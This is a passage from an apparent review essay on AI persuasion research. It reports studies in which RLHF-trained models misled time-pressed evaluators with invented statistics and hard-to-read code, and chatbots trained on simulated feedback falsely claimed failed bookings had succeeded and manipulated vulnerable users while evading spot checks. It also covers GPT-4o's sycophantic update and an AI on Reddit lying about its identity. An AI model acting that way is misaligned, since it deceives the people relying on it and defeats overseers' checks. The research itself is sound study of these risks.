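An AI fact-checker with web search rated 30% of the claims in those 500 conversations inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. Two professional fact-checkers also assessed a sample of messages, and the AI's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.84, so the AI's ratings are probably sound on average.

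Accuracy fell in several comparisons where persuasiveness rose. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made a smaller share of accurate claims than the August 2024 version, by 12.5 points. When the researchers told the newer version to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

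The models' false claims may not have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information strategy. However, this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the test was weak. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones and starts to invent them. If so, persuasion training need not always make a model less truthful. Imitation training, for example, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

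### When training rewards approval

Accidental pressure comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of post-training that teaches a model to earn high scores from a reward model based on people's judgements. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, observes that developers have deliberately trained recent models to produce particular psychological reactions in users. RLHF is an example, because it trains models to win approval, which is a psychological reaction.

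Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can teach a model to mislead its judges when nobody intends it to. They used models with 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models. They then gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The evaluators could read the passage and earned a bonus for correct decisions.

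After training, the evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had become better at supporting wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Training with a second reward model, based on judgements about this particular task, raised the acceptance of wrong answers by a similar amount, from 41.0% to 65.1%.

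Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where evaluators accepted 29.6% of faulty programs before training and 47.9% after. To imitate human checking automatically, the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward was therefore probably the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The time limit also mattered, because the passages would take most people about 15 minutes to read and the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. More time would probably have reduced the errors, but people who supervise AI systems are also often short of time.

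### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues found more extreme manipulation, but only of simulated users. Llama 3 8B played a chatbot, and other language models played its users, who gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give more replies like the ones users liked and fewer like the ones they disliked, and repeated the process. They designed some of the users to reward bad behaviour. In one setting, users who wanted to take drugs or steal approved of a chatbot that encouraged them. In another, users disliked being told that the chatbot had tried and failed to book a ticket.

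Within a few rounds the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful plans and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. When only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background information in the prompt. It encouraged their harmful desires and treated everyone else normally, so occasional checks on ordinary conversations would probably miss the behaviour.

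The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Neither worked reliably, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) than they had before the training.

The simulation made this kind of learning easier than it would be with real people. The researchers instructed a language model to give the vulnerable users traits that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users reliably rewarded manipulation. Real vulnerability is harder to recognise, and vulnerable people don't always reward whoever exploits them. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a chatbot can learn to find and exploit users who reward manipulation when its training includes their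 feedback. They measured the chatbot's propensity to manipulate, so how well it would manipulate real users remains unknown.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar soon happened in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT very sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

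The episode shows that accidental pressure can change how a widely used chatbot behaves, and that a developer can miss the change before release. It is much weaker evidence that such pressure leads to super-persuasion. A sycophantic chatbot gets approval by agreeing with people, whereas a super-persuader would have to convince them of views they reject. Agreeing with people may make their views firmer or more extreme, but it won't turn an opponent of a policy into a supporter. The experiments of Wen and colleagues suggest that training for approval does reward a model for persuading people about one subject, the quality of its own answers.

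The March 2025 version of GPT-4o in the levers study is a more suggestive case. It came out a month before the faulty update, and OpenAI is not known to have trained it to change political views, but it was less accurate than its predecessor and considerably more persuasive. Rewards for replies that users find impressive might explain both changes, or the model might have had a general tendency to write longer answers with more factual claims. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which parts of the training were responsible.

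### Practising on simulated persuadees

A developer could avoid the cost of human data by training a persuader against simulated people. A language model plays the person being persuaded and reports its belief before and after the persuader argues, and the change is the reward. The developer can run thousands of these conversations at once and use reinforcement learning to adjust the persuader itself, rather than only choose among its replies. But the persuader may learn what persuades the simulated people, which could differ from what persuades real ones.

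Researchers have built several such systems, but Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that these are usually evaluated in simulated conversations too. To compare simulated people with real ones, they had GPT-5 argue with people who rated their belief after every message. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs by about 44 points on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then partly reverted. The method divides any set of people into groups, so these may not be two distinct kinds of person, but the result shows that an average can hide large differences between people.

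Ordinary language models did not reproduce this behaviour well. A naive persuader moved them too easily, and the leading models ranked differently as persuaders when tested on a simulated persuadee of another design. If two simulations give different rankings, at least one is wrong, and training against it will reward the wrong things.

Moore and colleagues built their alternative around a small network of linked beliefs. For example, a person's belief that social media make people stupid might depend partly on whether they think short videos shorten attention spans. The program splits each message into separate claims, nudges the beliefs each claim bears on, and then has a language model write a reply that fits the new beliefs. A language model acting as judge gave these simulated persuadees 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for ordinary simulations.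 But looking human to a language model is a fairly easy test, and passing it doesn't show that a simulation can predict which of two arguments works better on real people. A simulation would have to do that to be useful for training.

The levers study offers some evidence that learned predictions transfer. Its reward model, in effect a simulation of people's reactions, was trained on tens of thousands of real conversations, and the Llama models became more persuasive with new participants by following its predictions. Skill learned from a simulation built on such data seems likely to transfer at least partly. There is much less reason to expect transfer when the simulation is a language model that is only told to act like a voter.

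### How much more training could add

None of these experiments used people's changes of mind as a reward for reinforcement learning on a leading model, so they don't show how far such training could go. A simple calculation suggests that it would be limited by how accurately the persuasiveness of replies can be judged. Suppose the true persuasive effects of a model's possible replies follow a bell curve. A perfect judge choosing the best of 12 replies would gain about 1.6 standard deviations over a random choice, and choosing from 1,000 would raise this to about 3.2. A judge whose scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true effects would get half of each gain. Doubling the judge's accuracy would therefore help about as much as writing 80 times as many replies, but it would require more data from real people. Reinforcement learning could go beyond the replies a model now writes, but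 it would depend on the same judge. The more strongly it optimised for the judge's scores, the more it would favour replies that the judge overrates.

Ordinary development has already narrowed the gap between untuned models and the best combinations of 2025. In the first two experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, commercial models that used the same information strategy, but had no special training in persuasion, moved people by 13.9 points. The best combinations in the levers study moved people by 15.9 points, although the issues and control groups differed.

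Both figures are far below the 41 points needed to bring 90% of the imaginary population described earlier to support a proposal. Scale alone won't close the gap, because at 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing, going from 15.9 to 41 would take about sixteen such increases, or ten million billion times as much computing. Training would have to produce much better ways of persuading people, as reinforcement learning produced new strategies in Go. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, each with a definite winner, while a model learning to persuade has no reward that is as exact and easy to obtain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also raises the possibility of hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, however a model is trained.

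## Experiments on the separate skills behind persuasion

The commercial models that beat debaters and canvassers had no special training in persuasion. Their developers had made them better at recalling facts, writing quickly and following a conversation, mostly for reasons unrelated to persuasion, and the models became more persuasive anyway. If super-persuasion could arise the same way, a developer might build it without rewarding a model for persuading people. How likely that is depends on how much each skill contributes to persuasion and how much further it can improve.

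### Holding AI to human speed

The best evidence concerns throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text. In the second of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI persuaders to the pace of the elite debaters from the first experiment. The targets were 51 words a message and 92 seconds a reply. The delays were easy to impose, but the models followed length instructions only loosely, some writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length every day to bring each model's average closer to the debaters'. If *E* is the debaters' average, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the sample already collected, the next day's request was (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*) words. For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations would next be asked for 45.

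| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Exchanges | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | 37 | – |
| Speed-limited AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 5 | −4.1 |

The speed-limited AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), while the loss against unrestricted AI was 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). Conversations with the two kinds of AI had almost the same number of exchanges, so keeping people talking for longer doesn't explain unrestricted AI's lead.

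People also rated the speed-limited AI about 11.8 points lower, on a 0–100 scale, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4. Less information seems to have mattered more than less warmth, although waiting a minute and a half for a two-sentence reply probably also made the conversation less enjoyable.

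Software randomly assigned people to the two kinds of AI, so the restriction almost certainly caused the loss. But the researchers limited length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered. Testing long messages sent slowly and short messages sent instantly would separate the two effects. The restricted AI was also still instructed to persuade by supplying information, which suits long messages. A model that had learned to argue briefly might have lost less.

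### Why claims may not be the cause

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI lost ground because it made fewer factual claims. They measure claim density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims in a whole conversation, not the number per word. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, claim density on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. After they adjusted for claims and left out the speed-limited AI, the gap between humans and AI shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

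A correlation this strong is easier to get from 13 averages than from thousands of individual conversations, because averaging removes most of the noise. Only four classes of human persuader took part in those two experiments, so the equally good fit among humans alone rests on very few points. More importantly, nobody assigned persuaders a number of claims to make. Persuaders who make many claims may also know more, write more clearly or answer objections more fully, and any of these could explain why they change minds. A receptive listener can also raise the number of claims by asking questions, which give the persuader more chances to state facts.

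The speed limit doesn't remove these problems, because it changed more than the number of claims. It also gave people more time between messages to think of objections, and it made the AI seem 7.5 points more human. Seeming more human could matter if people argue back harder against a partner they think is human.

The debaters' figures also fit the theory poorly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of their conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to fewer than five. The speed-limited AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues included this AI in their regression, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 3.0). Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

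Experiments that directly vary whether a model uses facts provide better evidence of causation. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, a model became far less persuasive when the researchers barred it from using facts, according to an account republished by The Good Men Project. This suggests that facts help, but it doesn't show that 40 facts work better than 20. The model may also have been less persuasive partly because avoiding facts made it sound evasive.

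Facts also seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In its second experiment, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (0.85), but not with the change in their behaviour (−0.16, indistinguishable from zero). An instruction to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. A system that got better only at supplying facts might therefore change more people's attitudes without getting more of them to act.

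### How far volume could go

Suppose, though, that the number of claims is the whole cause. Cutting claims from 37 to 12, about 1.6 halvings, reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points, so by simple extrapolation each doubling would add about 2.6 points. Unrestricted AI moves people by about 14 points, and bringing 90% of the imaginary population described earlier to support a proposal would take a shift of 41 points. Closing that 27-point gap would take between ten and eleven doublings, or roughly 50,000 claims in one conversation.

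At the AI's usual rate of one claim every 52 words, making about 50,000 claims would take 2.6 million words, which would take about 180 hours to read. The AI already writes about 1,900 words in a 14-minute conversation. An adult who reads 240 words a minute could read about 3,400 in that time if they did nothing else, but persuadees also have to type their replies. Filling all the available reading time would less than double the word count, a gain worth about two points.

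The AI could also make more claims in the same number of words. The speed-limited AI made a claim every 29 words, nearly twice the usual rate. At that rate, 3,400 words would contain about 117 claims, and the extrapolation gives an effect of about 18 points. This is probably an overestimate, because people absorb less as text gets denser, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that many claims in quick succession could leave people unable to tell what matters.

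The estimate of 2.6 points per doubling of the number of claims is uncertain. It falls to about 1.5 points if unrestricted AI is compared instead with the uncoached debaters, who made about three claims and moved people by 8.3 points. At that rate, a conversation would need several million claims to gain the missing 27 points. Under either estimate, AI can't reach super-persuasion in one conversation just by making more claims, and another skill would have to supply most of those 27 points.

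Which skill this might be depends on why making more claims persuades people, if it does. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that they can't tell apart with their data. Each claim might add a little to the case, people might treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, or more claims might make it likelier that a person meets the one argument that appeals to them. The last possibility is the most worrying. If only one of the 37 claims persuades a given person, a system that could predict which one could use the rest of the conversation to build on it.

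### Personal details

Early evidence suggested that AI could use personal details in this way. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. They gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participants, such as age and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, which corresponds to odds 81% higher than a human's. Without the facts, its lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

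The 81% figure compares a personalised AI with humans, so it combines any gain from the personal facts with any advantage GPT-4 already had. To measure the effect of the facts alone, a researcher has to compare GPT-4 with and without them. If GPT-4's lead over humans is significant with the facts but not without them, that doesn't establish that the facts made a difference, because both estimates of the lead are uncertain.

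Later experiments found much less benefit from customising messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried four AI strategies that varied how far the messages were customised and whether people interacted with the AI. All four changed attitudes, but neither customising nor interaction did much better than a single generic message. The far larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that using personal details added only 0.4 points. Unlike Argyle and colleagues, that study found a clear benefit from interaction, which reached 3.6 points with GPT-4.5, probably because its conversations averaged seven exchanges and gave the models a lot of room to supply information.

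Demographic facts may be poor clues to what will persuade someone. Two 45-year-old women who vote for the same party can oppose a housing policy for different reasons.

### Modelling the other person

Tailoring an argument usefully requires predicting how a particular person will react to it. None of these experiments varied the accuracy of such predictions while keeping the model and its knowledge the same. An experiment could do this by giving the model either the person's true history or a stranger's, without telling it which.

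*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that responding to a person's actual reasons may be a large part of persuading them. In its voice experiment, GPT-4o talked to people in Britain about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. When told to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, the model addressed the reasons of 83% of people who disagreed. When told to hold the opposite view, it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of those who disagreed, and it changed opinions much less. But the two positions also differ in how many good arguments exist for them, and the model used outside evidence more often when defending the view that feminism had not gone far enough.

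In a separate experiment at the University of British Columbia, GPT-4 and human persuaders each talked with participants about plans such as going vegan. The humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person, but GPT-4 was more persuasive, according to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025). GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences and offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands to buy or universities to attend. This suggests that GPT-4 persuaded people despite understanding them fairly poorly, and that a model that understood them better might be more persuasive.

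How much a system could gain by choosing the best approach for each person depends on how much one person's responses vary between approaches. Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 approaches, which move people by 14 points on average. The best of the 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above that average. A system that predicted responses perfectly would therefore close the 27-point gap if one person's responses had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If its predictions had a correlation of only 0.5 with the true responses, the standard deviation would have to be about 17 points.

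Nobody knows the real figure, because a researcher can't repeat a conversation with the same person and compare the results. About half of the persuadees in the experiment by Moore and colleagues barely changed their views, but that doesn't show whether a different argument would have persuaded them. If they had firm opinions or weren't paying attention, even perfect prediction would have had little effect on them.

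### Memory

Within a single conversation, memory can help only by giving the AI information from earlier conversations to start with, such as what the person said last month. It works like a richer profile, which could include how someone reasons, whom they trust and which arguments have worked on them before.

The closest relevant experiment is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers varied the subject of conversation and whether people used text, a neutral voice or an expressive one. Before the trial, they asked people whether they would turn to an AI or a human to talk about personal matters, among other things. They report that emotional support from the AI shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it, so a month of contact may change whom people want to talk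 to. The trial can't show what memory contributes, because it didn't compare an AI that remembers earlier conversations with one that forgets them.

An AI that remembers someone for years could also lose influence over them, because they have more time to notice when it misleads them. In the quiz experiment with paid persuaders, Claude lost influence as quiz takers apparently learned that its advice was unreliable.

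### Emotional tone

Friendliness makes a conversation more pleasant, but there is little sign that it changes minds. Frantzi and colleagues looked for social sycophancy, in which the model validates what people say and softens disagreement until it hardly challenges them. They found it in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the model's instructions. People who received it felt that the AI agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and rated the AI as more persuasive, but their opinions did not move measurably more than other people's.

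This is a weak test, because so few conversations lacked the flattery. The estimated association with opinion was −0.05 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard error of 0.25, so the data can't exclude an association of almost half a point in either direction. The largest effect of the AI's arguments in that experiment was only about one point. The researchers also didn't assign flattery at random, and the model may have flattered people most when it had the fewest arguments to offer. The result does show that people's reports of how persuasive an AI was are a poor guide to whether it persuaded them.

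Confident language doesn't seem to explain AI's lead over humans either. The quiz experiment linked Claude's success partly to its emphatic words. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for the difference did not reduce its lead.

Moore and colleagues scored AI persuaders' messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Only authority had a clear association with belief change, and surprisingly, it was negative. The pattern appeared both in 32 of their own conversations and in 750 debates from the study by Salvi and colleagues. Claiming expertise may irritate people, or persuaders may fall back on it when their other arguments are failing.

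### Voice

Speech lets an AI use pitch, rhythm and warmth, but slows it down. The 1,900 words that the AI writes in a typical text conversation would take almost 13 minutes of nonstop speech at 150 words a minute. The number of words is the best-supported explanation for AI's lead in text, so a talking AI would need its voice to make up for saying less.

Frantzi and colleagues tested spoken persuasion in an experiment with 616 people. About 450 of them talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it. The rest, a control group, recorded a short statement of their own views. The experiment measured views on feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI was assigned that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite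 one. With no assigned position, the AI still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The largest shift was close to 10% of the scale, similar to results in text. The researchers had told the model that produced it to keep to a position, but had not told it to persuade anyone, and they had limited its replies to around 90 words. So AI can persuade people in speech too. But the experiment had no text group, so the voice itself could have helped, hurt or made no difference. Moore and colleagues tested both text and audio and found that each persuaded people, but only 24 people used audio, and they could read a transcript as they listened.

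A much larger experiment varied the AI's voice. In May and June 2025, researchers at Brigham Young and Purdue universities arranged live phone calls between AI and about 4,300 American adults, according to Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive* (2026). Half of the participants discussed spending on national defence and half aid to the poor. The callers sounded male or female at random. The calls lasted two to three minutes and used GPT-4o with 14 synthetic voices, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век. The AI asked each person's position and then argued for the opposite one.

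The calls changed attitudes, and male and female voices were about equally persuasive. The subject mattered more than the voice's gender, and attitudes shifted more on defence than on aid. *The Sound of Persuasion*, an earlier summary by the researchers, described "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The later paper reports a small disadvantage that appeared only in an exploratory analysis of subgroups. The weaker claim is safer, because a researcher who examines enough subgroups will usually find a difference in one of them by chance.

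Tone made some difference in sales. In a field experiment reported in Jia's *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, gentle and stern voices sold better than a coquettish one, and plain statements worked better than questions. No single voice was best for all customers, products and days of the week. The gains from choosing a good voice may therefore depend on knowing the listener, which is the skill that AI has shown least.

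Software can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* describes research finding that people are more persuaded by voices like their own. It also describes a woman who sent a fraudster $5,400 after hearing what sounded like her daughter in a panic. The voice was persuasive because she already trusted her daughter. An AI that imitates someone the listener trusts avoids a stranger's main disadvantage, the lack of trust, but only for requests that the real person might plausibly make.

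### Arguing back less

Some of AI's persuasive power may come from how people behave towards it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person.

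People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see no point in trying with a machine whose position they assume is fixed. Arguing back strengthens people's beliefs by making them produce reasons for them, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

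Three further experiments support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, and also when they gave people the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer. Together, these results are good evidence that the AI's advantage came partly from people arguing with it less. However, Tomaino gives no effect sizes, and the topic was when to exercise, which few people feel strongly about.

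The label may matter less on subjects people care about more. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. These findings can all be true, because people with a strong belief to defend may argue with anyone, and a single labelled message gives readers no chance to argue.

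One component of AI's persuasive advantage depends on people believing that AI can't be persuaded. Unlike the other components, it doesn't improve as models do. It might fade as people gain experience with chatbots, because anyone who has watched one abandon a correct answer under mild pressure has reason to doubt that belief.

### Whether the gains add up

Several modest improvements might together produce super-persuasion, even if no single skill can. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI starts with an effect of 14 points and each improvement alone would raise it by a fifth, or 2.8 points.

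| How the improvements combine | Effect after six improvements (points) | Improvements needed to reach 41 points |
|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 42 | 6 |
| They add | 31 | 10 |
| Each adds half as much as the one before | 19.5 | No number is enough |

Most of the evidence so far points to the bottom row, or something like it. If claims work at all, each additional one quickly becomes less effective. At 2.6 points per doubling, one more claim adds about 0.3 points for a persuader who has made 12 and 0.1 points for one who has made 37. In the levers study, a reward model helped weak models much more than the companies' finished ones. Different skills may also substitute for each other, so that a persuader can win someone over with either a good story or a good statistic but gains little from using both. The people who are easiest to persuade will also have changed their minds already, so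 each further improvement has to work on a more resistant group.

Some skills could still multiply each other's effects. A long memory is very useful to an AI, but only if it can work out what the remembered facts imply. A listener who has stopped arguing back may also give weight to every claim. An experiment could test for this by varying two skills separately and together, then checking whether the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate ones. The most informative pair would be memory and the ability to predict a person's reactions, because neither has been properly tested alone and each would probably do little without the other.

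## Field trials, elections and whether effects last

Almost everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and earned money for finishing it. Outside the laboratory, a persuader first has to get people to talk about the subject, and they then have weeks or months to forget what they heard. Field trials, elections and follow-up surveys provide evidence on how much these two obstacles matter.

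### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The first long field trial of covert persuasion came out in November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

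Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The larger effect is close to the 20.3 points that Chen and colleagues measured when chatbots argued about college fees in a survey experiment. The people in the field trial were therefore about as easy to persuade as survey participants, so resistance to persuasion can't explain why the covert effect was so small.

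If the three groups were about equal in size, a comparison between two of them has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusts for people's initial views. The true covert effect could therefore be zero, but it is unlikely to exceed about 0.12, a third of the open conversation's effect.

The measured effect of 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy, so we can't judge how well covert arguments work without knowing how often the topic arose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person had 100 conversations in the eight weeks and that one conversation in a thousand touched on the policy. About 9.5% of people would then have discussed it at least once. If a covert argument worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would be 9.5% of 0.36, which is also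 0.034. If everyone had discussed the policy several times, the same average would mean that covert arguments hardly work. Rare exposure seems the more likely explanation, because most people probably rarely raise any single economic policy with a chatbot, but only a count of the relevant conversations could settle the question.

Timing may also explain some of the difference between 0.034 and 0.36. The open conversation took place after the eight weeks, whereas some covert arguments may have been weeks old when people gave their final answers. People who have just heard an open argument may also answer to please the researchers. The covert arguments gave users no cue to do this, so their smaller shift may be the more accurate measurement.

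Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This seems right for chatbots that wait for users to bring up a subject. The trial did not test chatbots that steer conversations towards politics or slant their answers on hundreds of subjects at once. An average over a thousand people could also hide a large effect on a few of them.

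### What remains after months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part in their experiments. About 69% of the people in the three policy experiments (2,782 people) rated the same proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero.

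People who had talked to the AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked to humans, and the AI kept its lead when the researchers adjusted for differences in who came back. The lead was now only 1.5 points.

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect, but this difference is not reliable because the upper end of the interval for the humans is 26%. The researchers had expected that the AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections, and attitudes formed without much thought tend not to last.

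Politeness probably doesn't explain the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up, but the follow-up can't show why the other 11 points disappeared. People may have changed their minds and then drifted back, or some may never have changed them.

Other experiments followed people for shorter periods.

| Conversation | Share of the initial effect that remained | Time since the conversation |
|---|---|---|
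| AI on British policy, 2026 | About 14% | 5 to 10 months |
| Humans on British policy, 2026 | About 5% | 5 to 10 months |
| GPT-4o in the levers study | Less than half | 1 month |
| AI on American presidential candidates | About a third | Several weeks |
| AI against conspiracy theories | Nearly all | 2 months |

The figure for candidates comes from PsyPost's report on the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. On political subjects, much of the effect seems to fade early. If the AI's effect on policy had faded at a constant rate from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months, it would have halved every 3.6 months, and 82% would have remained after one month. The levers study and the election experiments found that far less remained.

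It isn't clear why the effect on conspiracy theories lasted so much longer. One possible reason is that someone who changes their mind about a tax will keep hearing support for their old view from other people and the news, while someone who stops believing that the Moon landing was faked may seldom hear about it again. A fact that refutes a specific claim may also be easier to remember than an argument about a policy's costs and benefits.

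The effect on donations faded at least as completely. About four and a half months later, people from the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence per person to 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0).

A short-lived effect can still do lasting harm if the person acts on it at once. A charity keeps the money after the donor has forgotten the appeal, a voter can't take back a ballot, and a petition signature still counts after the signer's mood has passed. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points.

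A persuader could also repeat the conversation. Suppose each conversation adds 13 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later. With monthly conversations, the effect would approach 13/(1 − 0.4), or about 22 points, just after each conversation and fall to about 9 points before the next. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first and that the person keeps taking part. Even so, 22 points is far below the 41 needed for 90% support in the earlier illustration.

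### The covert trial on Reddit

The most impressive result outside a laboratory comes from an experiment that many people think should never have taken place. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers didn't tell anyone that a machine had written the replies. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract describing the project, gave the threat of AI-generated manipulation as its motivation.

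Linch reports that GPT-4o, the model behind the accounts, ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The same model had ranked at about the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid contractors to rate arguments written for similar posts. On a bell curve, those ranks are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. But the contractors judged how good an argument looked, while Reddit users reported whether it had changed their own minds, so the gap might come from the different measures as much as from the different settings.

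The AI also lied about who it was, posing in different replies as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. These lies could account for much of its success, because they let it claim first-hand experience and made disagreement seem callous. The comparison with human users can't separate the effect of these lies from the effect of skill at arguing.

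The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the experiment unrealistic, that they had checked the comments for harmful content before posting them, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the full study.

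Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks that this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That is a fair point about the tactics, but the audience was much less typical. People who post on ChangeMyView have chosen to read opposing arguments, and many enjoy doing so. The experiment therefore shows that AI can persuade strangers who aren't being paid and don't know they are in a study, but it provides little evidence about people who don't want to argue.

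### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

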